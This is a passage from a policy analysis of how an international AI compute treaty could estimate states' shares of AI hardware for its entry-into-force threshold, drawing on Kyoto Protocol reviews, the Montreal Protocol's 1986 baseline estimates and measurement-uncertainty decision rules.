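This deters a ratifying state from overstating its stock, but it helps one that wants to keep the treaty from entering into force. Suppose the ratifying states hold 12.2 million units and the others 7.8 million, a share of 61%. One ratifying state withholds its records for 2 million units, and reviewers apply the lowest Kyoto factor, 0.73. Its counted stock falls by 540,000 units and the ratifying states' share drops to 59.9%, below a 60% threshold. Kyoto's one-way rule would make this worse, because reviewers could not raise the figure of a ratifying state that deliberately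 understated its stock.

Cautious national figures also add up to a much more cautious total. Suppose ten ratifying states have equal stocks and unrelated errors, and reviewers set each figure so that there is a 25% chance that the true value is lower. The chance that the true total is lower than the sum of these figures is only about 2%, so entry into force would require near certainty that the threshold had been met, even though nobody had chosen that standard.

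A compute treaty should therefore let reviewers correct figures up or down and use their best estimate for each state. If negotiators want a safety margin, they can apply it once, to the combined share. Reviewers would still need a way to deal with a state that withholds records, such as getting the records from the chipmaker or the cloud company.

### Where the comparison with emissions fails

Governments calculate most carbon dioxide emissions from fuel use, and fuel is recorded in production, trade and tax statistics. When a state's figures for burning fuel are inadequate, reviewers can, under the UNFCCC rules, recalculate them from the country's total fuel supply or use estimates from the International Energy Agency. The preferred sources under these rules come from intergovernmental bodies and use the countries' own statistics. No such source exists for AI chips. Epoch AI is a private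 organisation and gets most of its data from companies.

The operator of a well-run data centre can count its accelerators exactly, whereas countries can only estimate their methane emissions. But chips are much easier to hide than a national coal industry. Suppose a state declares 1 million H100-equivalents and reviewers confirm every one. If it has another 200,000 at a secret site, its declared total is 17% too low, which is a larger error than the usual uncertainty of an entire emissions inventory.

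A review like the UNFCCC's wouldn't find a site that a state left out of its declaration. UNFCCC reviews check whether a state followed the agreed methods but don't test the result against independent measurements, as *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* points out. A compute review would have to devote part of its effort to looking for undeclared sites.

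Statistical checks would also be less useful for AI compute. In simplified reviews of developed countries' inventories, the secretariat looks for years in which the change in emissions was more than three standard deviations from the average change (UNFCCC's *Simplified review procedures for NIRs*). National emissions usually change slowly, so a jump is a reason to question the figure. But a country's AI compute can double when one campus opens, so reviewers would learn little about whether a new figure is right by comparing it with past ones.

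The Kyoto reviews also had more room for error. In the first commitment period, no state's emissions were so close to its target that uncertainty in its inventory decided whether it had complied. Under a compute treaty, the ratifying states' share of compute may well come that close to the threshold for entry into force, since each new ratification raises it and governments will be watching for the one that crosses the threshold.

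Finally, Kyoto's reviewers examined states that had accepted review along with their emissions targets, but many states outside a compute treaty will send no declaration to review.

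## Estimating the missing figures: the Montreal Protocol's 1986 baseline

When a state sends no declaration, the secretariat has to choose a figure for it. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) did this for dozens of countries in 1988, before the Montreal Protocol took effect. It wrote to governments that had not reported, told each one which estimate it planned to use, and treated silence as consent.

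Governments adopted the protocol in September 1987 to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It originally covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and solvents, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers.

### What Article 16 required

Under Article 16, the protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together represented at least two-thirds of "1986 estimated global consumption". Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. Because the threshold referred to estimated consumption, UNEP could use figures that no government had supplied.

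UNEP also had a mandate to start early. The conference that adopted the protocol passed a resolution calling on signatories to collect data, and asked UNEP's executive director to convene government experts within six months, according to UNEP's *Harmonization of data on production, imports and exports of substances* (1988). A similar resolution could give a compute treaty's interim secretariat a mandate to start work before the treaty enters into force.

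The threshold counted unweighted tonnes. For its later limits, the protocol multiplies each chemical's tonnage by a weight for the damage it does to ozone, from 0.6 for one of the CFCs to 10 for one of the halons. In 1988 scientists had not yet settled the weight of another halon, but UNEP noted that Article 16 didn't require that weight.

Leaving out the weights made little difference to the shares. In the figures members had reported for each chemical by 1990, halons made up 2.5% of the tonnage and 15% of the weighted total. Still, Western Europe and other Western states, including the United States, accounted for 69.6% of consumption without weights and 68.8% with them, because halons were a small part of consumption nearly everywhere. Leaving out the weights would be riskier in a compute treaty, because export controls have given China a different mix of chips from other countries.

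### How UNEP collected the figures

In March 1988, experts from 24 countries and the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, met in Nairobi. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1988) records that they agreed on a form for reporting 1986 production, imports and exports in metric tonnes. States worried about secrecy could give one total for the CFCs and one for the halons. The experts also accepted world production as an indicator of world consumption.

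UNEP had already compiled national figures from unofficial sources. One expert looked up his own country and complained that the sources contradicted each other. UNEP's staff asked governments to send their own data instead, and the meeting agreed that the executive director would treat whatever they sent as accurate and use UNEP's estimates only for missing figures. Under OPEC's rule, by contrast, outside estimates count even when a member has reported.

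On 5 May 1988, according to UNEP, its staff wrote to every government that had not yet reported. Each letter gave an estimate of the country's 1986 consumption, which UNEP would use for entry into force if it received no data by 15 August.

The *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989) gives different dates. It describes letters of 24 May and 6 June that asked countries to confirm UNEP's estimates and warned that UNEP would treat them as correct unless a country objected by 30 August. UNEP may have sent more than one round of letters, or the earlier document, marked as a first draft, may be wrong. Either way, governments had about three months to answer. A compute secretariat should publish its dates and keep proof of delivery, because a state could later claim that it never had a fair chance to reply.

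The draft prepared for a second meeting, in The Hague in October, put world consumption at 1,150,000 tonnes and gave each country a percentage of that total. By then 45 countries and the EEC had reported, but the Soviet Union, China, India and Brazil had not. UNEP asked the government experts to recommend that it use these percentages to determine entry into force.

All four countries sent experts to The Hague, so they could have challenged their figures in person. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1988) shows that 66 countries and the EEC had reported by the meeting, and that the world total had changed only slightly, to 1,149,000 tonnes.

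The EEC sent UNEP a single figure for its 12 members, and Britain, West Germany and Spain told UNEP that they would not report separately. This avoided double counting, but UNEP couldn't divide the figure between countries. A single figure would not work under the rule suggested earlier for compute, in which each EU member's chips count only when that member ratifies.

When UNEP wrote its October draft, seven countries, including the United States, had ratified, and UNEP estimated that they accounted for about 38% of consumption. In the draft, UNEP called for ratification by at least six more countries that together accounted for at least 40%, although four more with about 29% would have been enough under Article 16. UNEP may have wanted a safety margin.

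By the end of December 1988, 29 states and the EEC had ratified, and UNEP put their combined share of estimated 1986 world consumption at 83%. Seventy countries and the EEC had reported their figures by then, and the estimated world total had fallen to 1,140,000 tonnes. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, as planned.

### How accurate the estimates were

UNEP's *Revised Report on Data on Production, Imports, Exports and Consumption* (May 1990) put 1986 world consumption at 1,173,998 tonnes, about 34,000 tonnes or 3% more than the total used for entry into force. The total rose after governments replaced several of UNEP's estimates with actual data, so those estimates had been too low on balance. No country had objected to its estimate. UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991) lowered the total slightly to 1,171,976 tonnes.

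The lack of objections doesn't show that the estimates were right. A government that had never counted its CFCs couldn't tell whether UNEP's figure was too high or too low.

A rough comparison suggests that UNEP underestimated South Africa's consumption by about 8%. In May 1990, UNEP's estimates for member countries added up to 11,570 tonnes. Nearly all of this probably belonged to South Africa, which had just joined and was by far the largest consumer among the members without data. South Africa later reported 12,563 tonnes.

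UNEP could also compare consumption with production, which should be equal worldwide. Reported production came to 1,137,743 tonnes, 3% less than estimated consumption, and UNEP attributed the gap to producers that had not reported. This comparison could have revealed a large error in the world total, but not whether UNEP had assigned consumption to the wrong countries.

### Why the error did no harm

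The ratifying countries consumed 83% of 1,140,000 tonnes, or about 946,000, and all other countries consumed about 194,000. The table shows how the ratifying countries' share changes if UNEP underestimated consumption in the other countries.

| Consumption of countries that had not ratified | World total (tonnes) | Ratifying countries' share |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated in 1988 | 1,140,000 | 83% |
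| 34,000 tonnes higher | 1,174,000 | 81% |
| Twice the estimate | 1,334,000 | 71% |
| 2.4 times the estimate | 1,419,000 | 67% |

Even if all the missing consumption belonged to countries outside the protocol, the share would have fallen by only about two percentage points. It would have dropped below two-thirds only if those countries had consumed more than 2.4 times as much as UNEP estimated.

The largest consumers had also ratified by the end of 1988. In UNEP's 1991 figures, the United States had 28% of world consumption, the EEC 27%, and Japan and the Soviet Union 11% each. These four met the two-thirds condition on their own, so UNEP's estimates for small countries could hardly affect the result.

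Countries' shares can contain larger errors even when the error in the world total is small. In October 1988 UNEP put the combined share of seven countries at 38%, but by the 1991 figures it was 32%. UNEP's documents don't explain the difference. The draft may contain a mistake, or one of the large countries may have revised its figure. The six-point difference didn't matter once the ratifying countries had reached 83%, but it would have at 70%.

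A compute treaty could pass its threshold by a much smaller margin. If the secretariat made an error like UNEP's and missed hardware in non-ratifying states equal to 3% of the world total, ratifying states that appeared to hold exactly 60% would actually hold 58%.

### What was still missing in 1990

Once the protocol was in force, each member had to report its 1986 data within three months of joining. UNEP had sent four rounds of requests by May 1990, when the protocol had 57 members, including the EEC.

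| Members' 1986 data, May 1990 | Number |
|---|---|
| Complete | 21 |
| Incomplete | 16 |
| No answer | 10 |
| Said that they had no data | 4 |
| Said that another member's report covered them | 4 |
| Deadline not yet reached | 2 |

These numbers make the gaps look more serious than they were. Joint reports covered five of the ten members that had not reported individually, including Britain and Italy. The other five were Cameroon, Fiji, Iceland, Trinidad and Tobago, and Uganda. UNEP still estimated about 75,000 tonnes itself across members and non-members, or 6% of world consumption. It entered zero for many of the smallest non-members.

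Incomplete data caused more trouble for the protocol's limits than for its entry into force. Article 16 required only one total per country, but the limits weighted each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, so they required a separate figure for each. Several countries could give only a combined total for all the CFCs and halons.

Customs records were part of the problem. The controlled chemicals, in pure form, shared the code 2903.40 with substances the protocol didn't control, and mixtures fell under an even broader code, much as today's server codes cover both AI hardware and other computers. In April 1990, a committee of the World Customs Organisation adopted separate codes, but its procedures didn't allow a formal change before 1996, so it recommended that countries add the codes to their national lists in the meantime.

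Better codes would have solved only part of the problem. A group of experts convened by the protocol's members found that customs officers often couldn't recognise the chemicals, which arrived under many trade names. Some importers kept their data secret, and others didn't know enough to provide any. According to UNEP, the experts suggested asking an international panel of manufacturers for regional figures. This would work better for AI chips, since a handful of companies design most of them.

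Many governments were silent because they lacked staff or money. Uganda and the Maldives, for example, asked for help. In 1991 the members made it easier for such countries to comply. Silence had been treated as consent to the estimate, but UNEP's *Decision III/7* let a developing country with an estimated consumption below 0.3 kilograms per person meet its duty to report 1986 data by telling the secretariat that it accepted the estimate.

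By July 2026, every member of the protocol except Armenia had reported its 2024 data, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). But the protocol has had more than 35 years to reach this point, and a fund that pays for help. A compute secretariat would be working at the stage UNEP had reached in 1988.

### How countries correct a baseline now

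The protocol's members have since added other chemicals, including hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Most developing countries' HFC limits depend on their consumption in 2020 to 2022. A country that finds a mistake in those figures can ask to change them, and it has a reason to prefer a higher baseline, which lets it consume more later.

UNEP's *Decision XV/19* sets out the evidence a country needs to correct a figure. The country must identify the year with the wrong figure and propose a new one. It must also explain how it collected both figures, why the old one is incorrect, and why the new one should be believed. Supporting documents can include invoices, surveys, and shipping or customs papers from the country itself or its trading partners. If these aren't enough, the country can invite a representative of the Implementation Committee, a group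 of ten member states, to examine the evidence on site.

The committee considered requests from six countries in autumn 2025, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). Its recommendations, which UNEP publishes in an online table, include these four. The figures are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each gas by its effect on the climate.

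| Country | HFC years in question | Recommendation | New figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 2020–2022 | Approve | 1.90, 1.73 and 1.72 million |
| Morocco | 2020–2022 | Approve | 2.60, 1.65 and 2.17 million |
| Brazil | 2022 | Approve | 79.4 million |
| Armenia | 2020–2022 | Ask for more evidence | None yet |

The committee said Armenia could either send the missing information, preferably by 31 March 2026, or have its consumption in the baseline years verified and then keep or revise its request. Somalia's request also failed for lack of evidence, and some of the missing evidence may have been confidential.

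The committee only makes recommendations, and the full meeting of members decides. In November 2025, the members adopted UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/9*, which covers eleven countries, including Guinea, Morocco and Brazil. Armenia's request was back before the committee in July 2026, by which time it had been on the agenda of three successive meetings.

Morocco's case shows why the committee asks for proof. Its reported consumption for 2024 had appeared to exceed its limit, and UNEP records that the revised baseline confirmed its compliance. Nothing suggests that the correction was false, but if nobody checked, any country in breach of its limit could appear to comply by inflating its baseline.

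In 1988 UNEP accepted governments' figures without asking for invoices. The requirement for evidence came later, for changes to baselines that countries had already reported. A compute treaty should require evidence from the start, because its first figures will decide whether it takes effect.

### A default letter for compute

UNEP's method would work for compute with some changes. Soon after the reference date, the secretariat would write to every state that had not sent a declaration. The letter would give the default estimate in H100-equivalents, explain how it was calculated, describe what evidence could change it, and set a deadline. A three-month deadline worked in 1988 and would probably be enough again.

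Suppose the secretariat knows of 210,000 H100-equivalents that a country has imported. It subtracts 20,000 that the country re-exported and 10,000 that were not yet running, and proposes an estimate of 180,000. The government replies with shipping papers showing that another 50,000 went to a neighbouring country. The secretariat lowers the estimate to 130,000. If the 50,000 are installed in the neighbouring country, the secretariat also has to add them to that country's estimate and send its government a new letter.

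Small states could accept their estimates with a short form, as under UNEP's *Decision III/7*. Like UNEP, the secretariat could also enter zero where it knows of no relevant activity, in this case for states with no known AI hardware. If 100 such states had 500 H100-equivalents each, the error would be 50,000, or 0.25% of a world total of 20 million.

Old data would be a bigger problem for an AI treaty than it was in 1988. UNEP's figures were two years old when the Montreal Protocol took effect. Between 1986 and 1989, according to UNEP, consumption fell by 23% in the EEC and rose by 28% in Japan. If the world's stock of AI compute kept doubling every nine months, it would be about six times as large after two years. The letters would therefore have to go out within weeks of the reference date, so the secretariat should have draft estimates ready beforehand.

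Treating silence as consent also creates a bias. A state will correct an estimate that hurts its interests and may ignore one that helps them. Suppose ten states oppose the treaty and have not ratified it. Each holds 400,000 H100-equivalents, but the secretariat estimates 480,000 for five of them and 320,000 for the other five. The errors cancel, so the estimated total of 4 million is correct. The five with low estimates then prove their true figures, because a larger stock outside the treaty makes the threshold harder to reach. The five with high estimates stay silent, so the total rises to 4.4 million.

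If the ratifying states hold 12.4 million and all other states hold 8 million, the true share is 60.8%. With the extra 400,000 counted, the share appears to be 59.6%, and the treaty misses a 60% threshold even though every correction was honest. The secretariat should therefore keep checking its estimates for silent states until the deadline, and revise them when it finds better evidence.

### Would a major power stay silent?

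The closest case in the Montreal documents is China, which had not joined the protocol and for which UNEP's estimate was still in use in May 1991. But China was then a small consumer for its size. UNEP's estimates for all 19 non-members in the same position, including China, came to about 46,000 tonnes, or 4% of the world total, so China had little reason to dispute its share.

The Soviet Union had about 11% of consumption and did report, though not in time for UNEP's October draft. In 1991 UNEP was still asking for clarification, because the Soviet figures it had counted for 1986 were labelled as 1990 data. If UNEP had left the Soviet Union out of the calculation altogether, the ratifying countries would still have had about 81%.

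A major power with a large stock of AI chips would have more reason to respond, because its estimate would be public, would bear on its military and economic standing, and might determine whether its rivals became bound by the treaty. But it would also have reasons to withhold data, since a detailed reply would reveal where its hardware was and might look like acceptance of a treaty it opposed. It would therefore most likely object without giving evidence, or give a national total that nobody could check, such as the exaflops figure that China already publishes.

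As UNEP later described the 1988 letters, it would treat an estimate as correct if the country did not object, but the letters made no provision for an objection. A compute treaty should provide that an estimate stands until the state supplies evidence for a different figure. Otherwise a state could object without evidence and leave the secretariat with no usable figure.

The default estimate for the United States would rarely decide whether the treaty entered into force. The United States would have to send a declaration if it ratified, and the other states couldn't reach a high threshold without it.

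The estimate for China could matter more. Uncertainty about smuggled chips alone means its stock could be between about 1.5 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a difference equal to 6.5% of a world total of 20 million. If the secretariat added up national estimates to get the world total, much of this uncertainty could carry over into the ratifying states' share.

The experts of March 1988 accepted world production as a measure of world consumption, which suggests a way around this. If the compute secretariat likewise took the world total from chip sales, as suggested earlier, it would not need to know how many of the chips were in China. It would still need an estimate of the chips that Chinese companies make, but the two leading analysts' figures for Huawei's 2025 output differ by only about 170,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the world total. China could narrow that gap by answering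 the letter with production figures, even if it refused to identify any data centres.

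## Combining the evidence and deciding close cases

After the reviews and the letters to silent states, the secretariat has accepted declarations, corrected declarations and default estimates. It must turn these into one figure per state, then combine the figures into a single share. The treaty also needs a rule for cases where the uncertainty in that share is larger than the share's distance from the threshold.

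### Making the figures comparable

Every figure should be in H100-equivalents, cover chips installed on the reference date, and follow the same rule for assigning chips to states. Even a single dataset can mix definitions. Epoch AI's ownership data counts most of xAI's chips when they start running, but the large cloud companies' chips when Nvidia records the sale. Nvidia often records a sale when it delivers the chips to a server assembler, which can be months before they are in use.

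Including chips that aren't yet powered can change a compute total by more than the uncertainty in the estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the cloud company CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 758,000 to 805,000. Adding the chips it had bought but couldn't yet power raises the figure to 852,000. That increase of 71,000 is larger than the full width of the range, which is 47,000.

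Epoch AI checked the lower figure in two ways. The figure implied 2025 revenue of $4.93 billion, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. A calculation from CoreWeave's power capacity gave 734,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI treats as consistent with that figure. But 734,000 is below the bottom of the range, so the range may be too narrow.

The ranges also need a common form. Statisticians use the standard error, which is the typical size of an error. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the true value is within one standard error of the estimate about two-thirds of the time. Epoch AI generally gives 90% ranges, while emissions inventories use 95% ranges, according to UNFCCC's *Uncertainty analysis in GHG inventories* (2025). A range of plus or minus 20% means a standard error of 12% if it is a 90% range and 10% if it is a 95% range. Most of Epoch AI's ranges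 for chip sales run from the estimate divided by about 1.5 to the estimate multiplied by about 1.5, which means a standard error of roughly 25%.

### Removing double counts

In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other" owners. The error added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total. If ratifying states held 12.4 million H100-equivalents and other states held 7.6 million, the ratifying states' share would be 62%. Counting an extra million in non-ratifying states would reduce that share to 59%.

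After Epoch AI corrected the mistake, its ownership total matched its sales total. The secretariat can check its national figures against chip sales in the same way.

If a gap remains and nobody can find its cause, the secretariat can spread it over the least certain estimates and leave verified declarations alone. Suppose the national figures add up to 20.5 million, the sales data reliably give 20 million, and only two states' figures are in doubt, with standard errors of 400,000 and 200,000. The correction should be split in proportion to the squares of the errors, or 4 to 1, so the secretariat would subtract 400,000 from the first state's figure and 100,000 from the second's. Doing this before looking for the cause could hide a mistake like the one with Oracle's chips.

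Combining sources that assign chips to countries differently can also cause double counting. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents for China includes Western cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent. A location-based rule would count those chips towards the countries where the data centres are. A second analyst at ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI companies need and got 2.8 million, though he acknowledged a lot of guesswork. The two figures nearly match, but neither measures the chips located in China.

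### One figure for each state

Suppose a state has sent no declaration, the reference date is 31 December, and the secretariat has two independent sources.

| Source | Original figure | Adjustments | Comparable figure | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade records | 700,000 delivered by 31 December | −100,000 not yet running | 600,000 | 120,000 |
| Satellite images | 400,000 running at large sites on 30 September | +104,000 for three months' growth, +36,000 for small sites | 540,000 | 60,000 |

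The usual method weights each figure by one divided by the square of its standard error. The satellite figure has half the standard error of the trade figure, so it gets four times the weight. The combined estimate is (600,000 + 4 × 540,000) ÷ 5, or 552,000, with a standard error of about 54,000. If both sources relied on the same report, this standard error would be too small, as explained earlier for averaging.

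If the trade records had pointed to 900,000, the average would be 612,000. The formula would still give a standard error of 54,000, because it uses only the errors stated for each source. But the two estimates would differ by 360,000, or 2.7 times the standard error of their difference. The secretariat should look for the reason before it averages estimates that differ this much.

The secretariat should also keep a public list of unresolved disagreements, with both figures, the likely cause and the number of chips involved. One entry could be the gap Epoch AI found between Chinese and Malaysian trade records, of up to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. If those chips moved from a ratifying state to a non-ratifying one, the ratifying states' share would fall from 62% to 61.1%. With a 60% threshold, the secretariat could leave that dispute open unless other corrections brought the share closer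 to it.

### The error in the share

The next step is to combine the national errors. Suppose the non-ratifying states' 7.6 million units consist of 4 million in state P, 2.4 million in state Q and 1.2 million in a group of small states. Their standard errors are 1 million, 500,000 and 200,000. If these errors are independent, their squares add up, so the error of the total in millions is

√(1.0² + 0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.14

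This is 15% of 7.6 million. Suppose the same calculation gives an error of 8% for the ratifying states' 12.4 million. If S is the ratifying states' share, and *a* and *b* are the relative errors of the two totals, the standard error of the share is approximately

S × (1 − S) × √(*a*² + *b*²)

The first part, S × (1 − S), shows how strongly the share reacts. At 62%, a 1% increase in the ratifying states' stock raises the share by about 0.24 percentage points, and a 1% increase in the others' stock lowers it by the same amount. In this example, the standard error is

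0.62 × 0.38 × √(0.08² + 0.15²) = 0.2356 × 0.17 ≈ 0.04

or 4 percentage points. The estimate of 62% is therefore half a standard error above the 60% threshold. Under a normal distribution, the chance that the ratifying states have really reached 60% is about 69%. To be 95% sure, the estimate would have to be 1.64 standard errors above the threshold, or about 66.6%.

If the secretariat takes the world total from chip sales instead of estimating the other states' stock, the formula becomes S × √(*a*² + *w*²), where *w* is the relative error of the world total. With *w* at 5% and the ratifying states' error still at 8%, the standard error would be 5.8 points, which is larger than before. If reviewers had reduced the ratifying states' error to 3%, the standard error would be 3.6 points. Using the sales total therefore works best when the ratifying states' declarations are accurate.

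### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A conversion error changes the ratifying states' share only if it affects some chips more than others, such as chips used mainly by non-ratifying states. Suppose the secretariat counts 1 million units of Huawei chips in non-ratifying states, based on an official total of operations per second. If it mistook 8-bit operations for 16-bit ones, the correct figure is 500,000, and the ratifying states' share is 63.6% instead of 62%.

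Treating a shared error as two separate ones makes the share look less certain than it is. Suppose the errors of 8% and 15% both include the same 6% conversion error. Removing it leaves errors of 5.3% and 13.7%, lowers the standard error of the share to 3.5 points, and raises the chance that the threshold has been reached from 69% to 72%. IPCC guidance therefore includes covariances, which measure how far two errors move together, in the ideal information for an uncertainty estimate.

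Monte Carlo simulation can handle errors shared across estimates, as the GHG Management Institute points out for inventories that use one emission factor in several places. For the treaty, each draw would use the same value of the shared conversion for every state and separate values for the independent errors. The fraction of results at or above 60% is the chance that the ratifying states have reached the threshold.

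Simulation is also better for lopsided ranges, because the simple formula assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled to China, for example, extends much further above the median than below it.

### Four rules for a close result

Laboratories have a similar problem when they test whether a product is within a legal limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), reproduces an international guide on the subject, JCGM 106. The guide defines a decision rule as a documented rule for how measurement uncertainty affects the choice to accept or reject an item. Many such rules use a guard band, a gap between the legal limit and the measured value at which the decision changes.

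The simplest rule compares the best estimate with the limit, so an estimate of 62% would bring the treaty into force. The guide calls this "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", because both sides bear the consequences of a wrong decision. If the estimate is almost exactly at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%, so laboratories usually limit the uncertainty as well. UKAS, the British body that accredits laboratories, explains in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) why simple acceptance is not a valid decision rule on its own. A treaty could likewise use the best estimate only if its standard error was no more than 3 percentage points. The 62% estimate has a standard error of 4 points, so it would not qualify.

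A high-confidence rule puts the guard band above the threshold, so 95% confidence requires an estimated share of at least 66.6%. The default rule in the industrial standard ISO 14253-1 uses twice the standard error, which would require 68% and reduce the chance of wrong acceptance to 2.3% or less. A high-confidence rule protects ratifying states from becoming bound too early, but it also helps governments that want to block the treaty and gives them a reason to withhold data. If non-ratifying states did so and the error in their total rose from 15% to 25%, the ratifying states would need about 70% instead of 66.6%.

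A presumption in favour of entry into force puts the guard band below the threshold. The guide describes a similar rule for speeding tickets. If a radar has a standard error of 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a 100 km/h limit should issue a ticket only if the reading is about 107 km/h or more. Under such a rule, the treaty would take effect unless the secretariat was 95% sure that the share was below 60%, so an estimate of 53.4% would be enough. This favours governments that want the treaty to start, and greater uncertainty would help them. But states that ratified on condition of 60% participation could be bound when participation was only a little over half.

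The fourth rule requires a recount when the estimate falls within a band around the threshold. The guide mentions measuring again as an alternative to accepting or rejecting an item. In its example, a laboratory screens animal products for a steroid with a limit of 2.00 micrograms per litre. A reading of 2.37 or more makes the sample suspect and leads to a confirmation test. The International Maritime Organization similarly recounted merchant tonnage when its ballast water convention came close to its threshold.

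| Rule | Estimated share needed | Result at 62% | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 60% | Takes effect | Neither side |
| 95% confidence | 66.6% | Does not take effect | States that oppose the treaty or fear being bound too early |
| Presumption in favour | 53.4% | Takes effect | States that want the treaty to start |
| Recount band | 66.6% at once, or between 53.4% and 66.6% after a recount | Recount | States that gain from delay |

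The guide treats the choice of limits as a policy decision. For a compute treaty, the best way to settle a close case seems to be a single recount within a fixed deadline, followed by a decision based on the best estimate. Negotiators should write the band for close cases into the treaty in percentage points, for example from 56% to 64%, so that nobody can widen it by withholding data. If they want more assurance that enough hardware is covered, they can openly choose a higher threshold.

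A recount may not make the result any more certain. Suppose new evidence halves the error for state P but raises its stock from 4 million to 4.4 million units. The standard error of the share falls from 4 to 2.9 points, but the share also falls, to 60.8%. The chance that the ratifying states have reached 60% therefore drops from 69% to about 61%. Because a recount can leave this much uncertainty, the treaty needs a final rule that applies after it regardless of how much remains.

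### Which figures are worth improving

The closer the estimate is to the threshold, the more accurate the figures have to be. The table shows the largest standard error each of the two totals can have for the secretariat to be 95% sure that the share is above 60%. It assumes that both totals have the same relative error and that the errors are independent.

| Estimated share | Distance from threshold | Largest error in each total |
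|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1 point | 1.8% |
| 62% | 2 points | 3.6% |
| 65% | 5 points | 9.4% |
| 70% | 10 points | 20% |

The Montreal Protocol's 3% error in 1988 was harmless because the ratifying countries' share was far above two-thirds. A 60% threshold would probably not produce a close result for AI compute either. Even if the two totals had errors of 8% and 15%, the American share of 72% would be about 3.5 standard errors above 60%. Close results are more likely at a threshold such as 75%.

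When a result is close, the secretariat should concentrate on the largest errors. The UNFCCC recommends a similar approach for emissions, in which governments use each source's contribution to the total uncertainty to help decide what to improve. In the earlier example, state P accounts for 78% of the squared error in the non-ratifying states' total, state Q for 19% and the small states for 3%. If better data halved the error for P without changing its estimated stock, the chance that the threshold had been reached would rise from 69% to 75%. Perfect data for all the small states would leave it at 69%.

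Some mistakes also change the share more than others. Any one of these corrections would reduce the estimate from 62% to exactly 60%:

| Correction | Number of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Remove units from the ratifying states' total | 1 million |
| Add units to the other states' total | 667,000 |
| Move units from ratifying to other states | 400,000 |

Moving chips between ratifying and non-ratifying states has the largest effect on the share because it lowers one group's total and raises the other's. It is therefore worth looking for more evidence on smuggling. Suppose the secretariat has used Epoch AI's median estimate and moved 660,000 smuggled units from ratifying states to China, which has not ratified. If the true figure were 1.06 million, which is well within Epoch AI's range of up to 1.6 million, the ratifying states' share would be 60%.

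The OIML guide recommends weighing the cost of a more precise measurement against its benefit. If visits to ten small states couldn't change the result, reviewers should visit one large state instead.

### Growth during the count

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, or grew nearly 10% a month. Even if it now doubles only every nine months, it grows 8% a month. Using two sources dated a month apart can therefore cause an error as large as the 8% assumed for all the ratifying states' figures.

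Suppose the ratifying states' declarations refer to 31 December, but the satellite images of other states date from the end of March. In those three months, the other states' stock would have grown from 7.6 to about 9.6 million units. The ratifying states' share would appear to be 56% instead of 62%, and the calculated standard error would not reflect the mistake.

The secretariat can estimate a country's stock on the reference date from earlier and later figures, because the combined growth of many sites is fairly smooth. A single large site can grow in jumps, as xAI's Colossus did, so the secretariat should ask when each new part opened instead of taking a midpoint.

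Growth in AI compute also makes it harder to complete the evidence. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. By November it listed 99 sites, but its estimated coverage had risen by only one percentage point, perhaps partly because the world total had also grown.

The shares may keep changing after the count is finished. If the ratifying states' stock doubles in the following year while the other states' stock grows to 2.5 times its size, the ratifying states' share falls from 62% to about 57%. The treaty should specify that only the shares on the reference date count. Otherwise, governments could demand a new count whenever growth had moved the shares in their favour.

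The same rule should apply to states that ratify later. Suppose the ratifying states have 11.6 million of 20 million units, or 58%, and a state that had 600,000 on the reference date ratifies eight months later. The share rises to 12.2 million of 20 million, or 61%. By then the new member may have 1.1 million units, but adding its current stock to everyone else's old figures would inflate the share to 62%.

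The figures will go out of date, though. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold in the year after the reference date, about 60% of it will be newer than that date by the end of the year. Negotiators could let the figures expire after 12 months and start a new count with a new reference date. The reviews, the replies from silent states and any recount would all have to be finished within those 12 months.

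## Keeping national figures confidential

If the share of AI compute is close to the treaty's threshold, checking whether it has been met requires better figures, but the governments that have them may be the least willing to disclose them. Calculating the share requires each state's compute stock, but not everyone has to see it. A few officials could see the figures and keep them secret, or states could calculate the share jointly without showing their figures to anyone.

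### What governments and companies want to hide

Governments have the strongest reasons to hide military and intelligence systems. Including these in a national total hides them only if outsiders can't estimate the rest accurately. Suppose a state declares 300,000 H100-equivalents, and analysts put its commercial data centres at 250,000, give or take 10,000. They can infer that the government has roughly 40,000 to 60,000. The same subtraction reveals much less about the United States, because a 5% error in an estimate of 14 million is 700,000 units.

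Companies want to keep the size of their chip fleets secret. An exact count of Google's TPUs would help competitors judge how much computing power the company can use or sell, and would help suppliers negotiate prices. In a country where one company owns nearly all the chips, publishing the national total would reveal the approximate size of that company's fleet.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers declarations of who owns AI hardware less sensitive than declarations of how they use it, which would include the AI models themselves. The paper accepts that an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases despite a similar risk.

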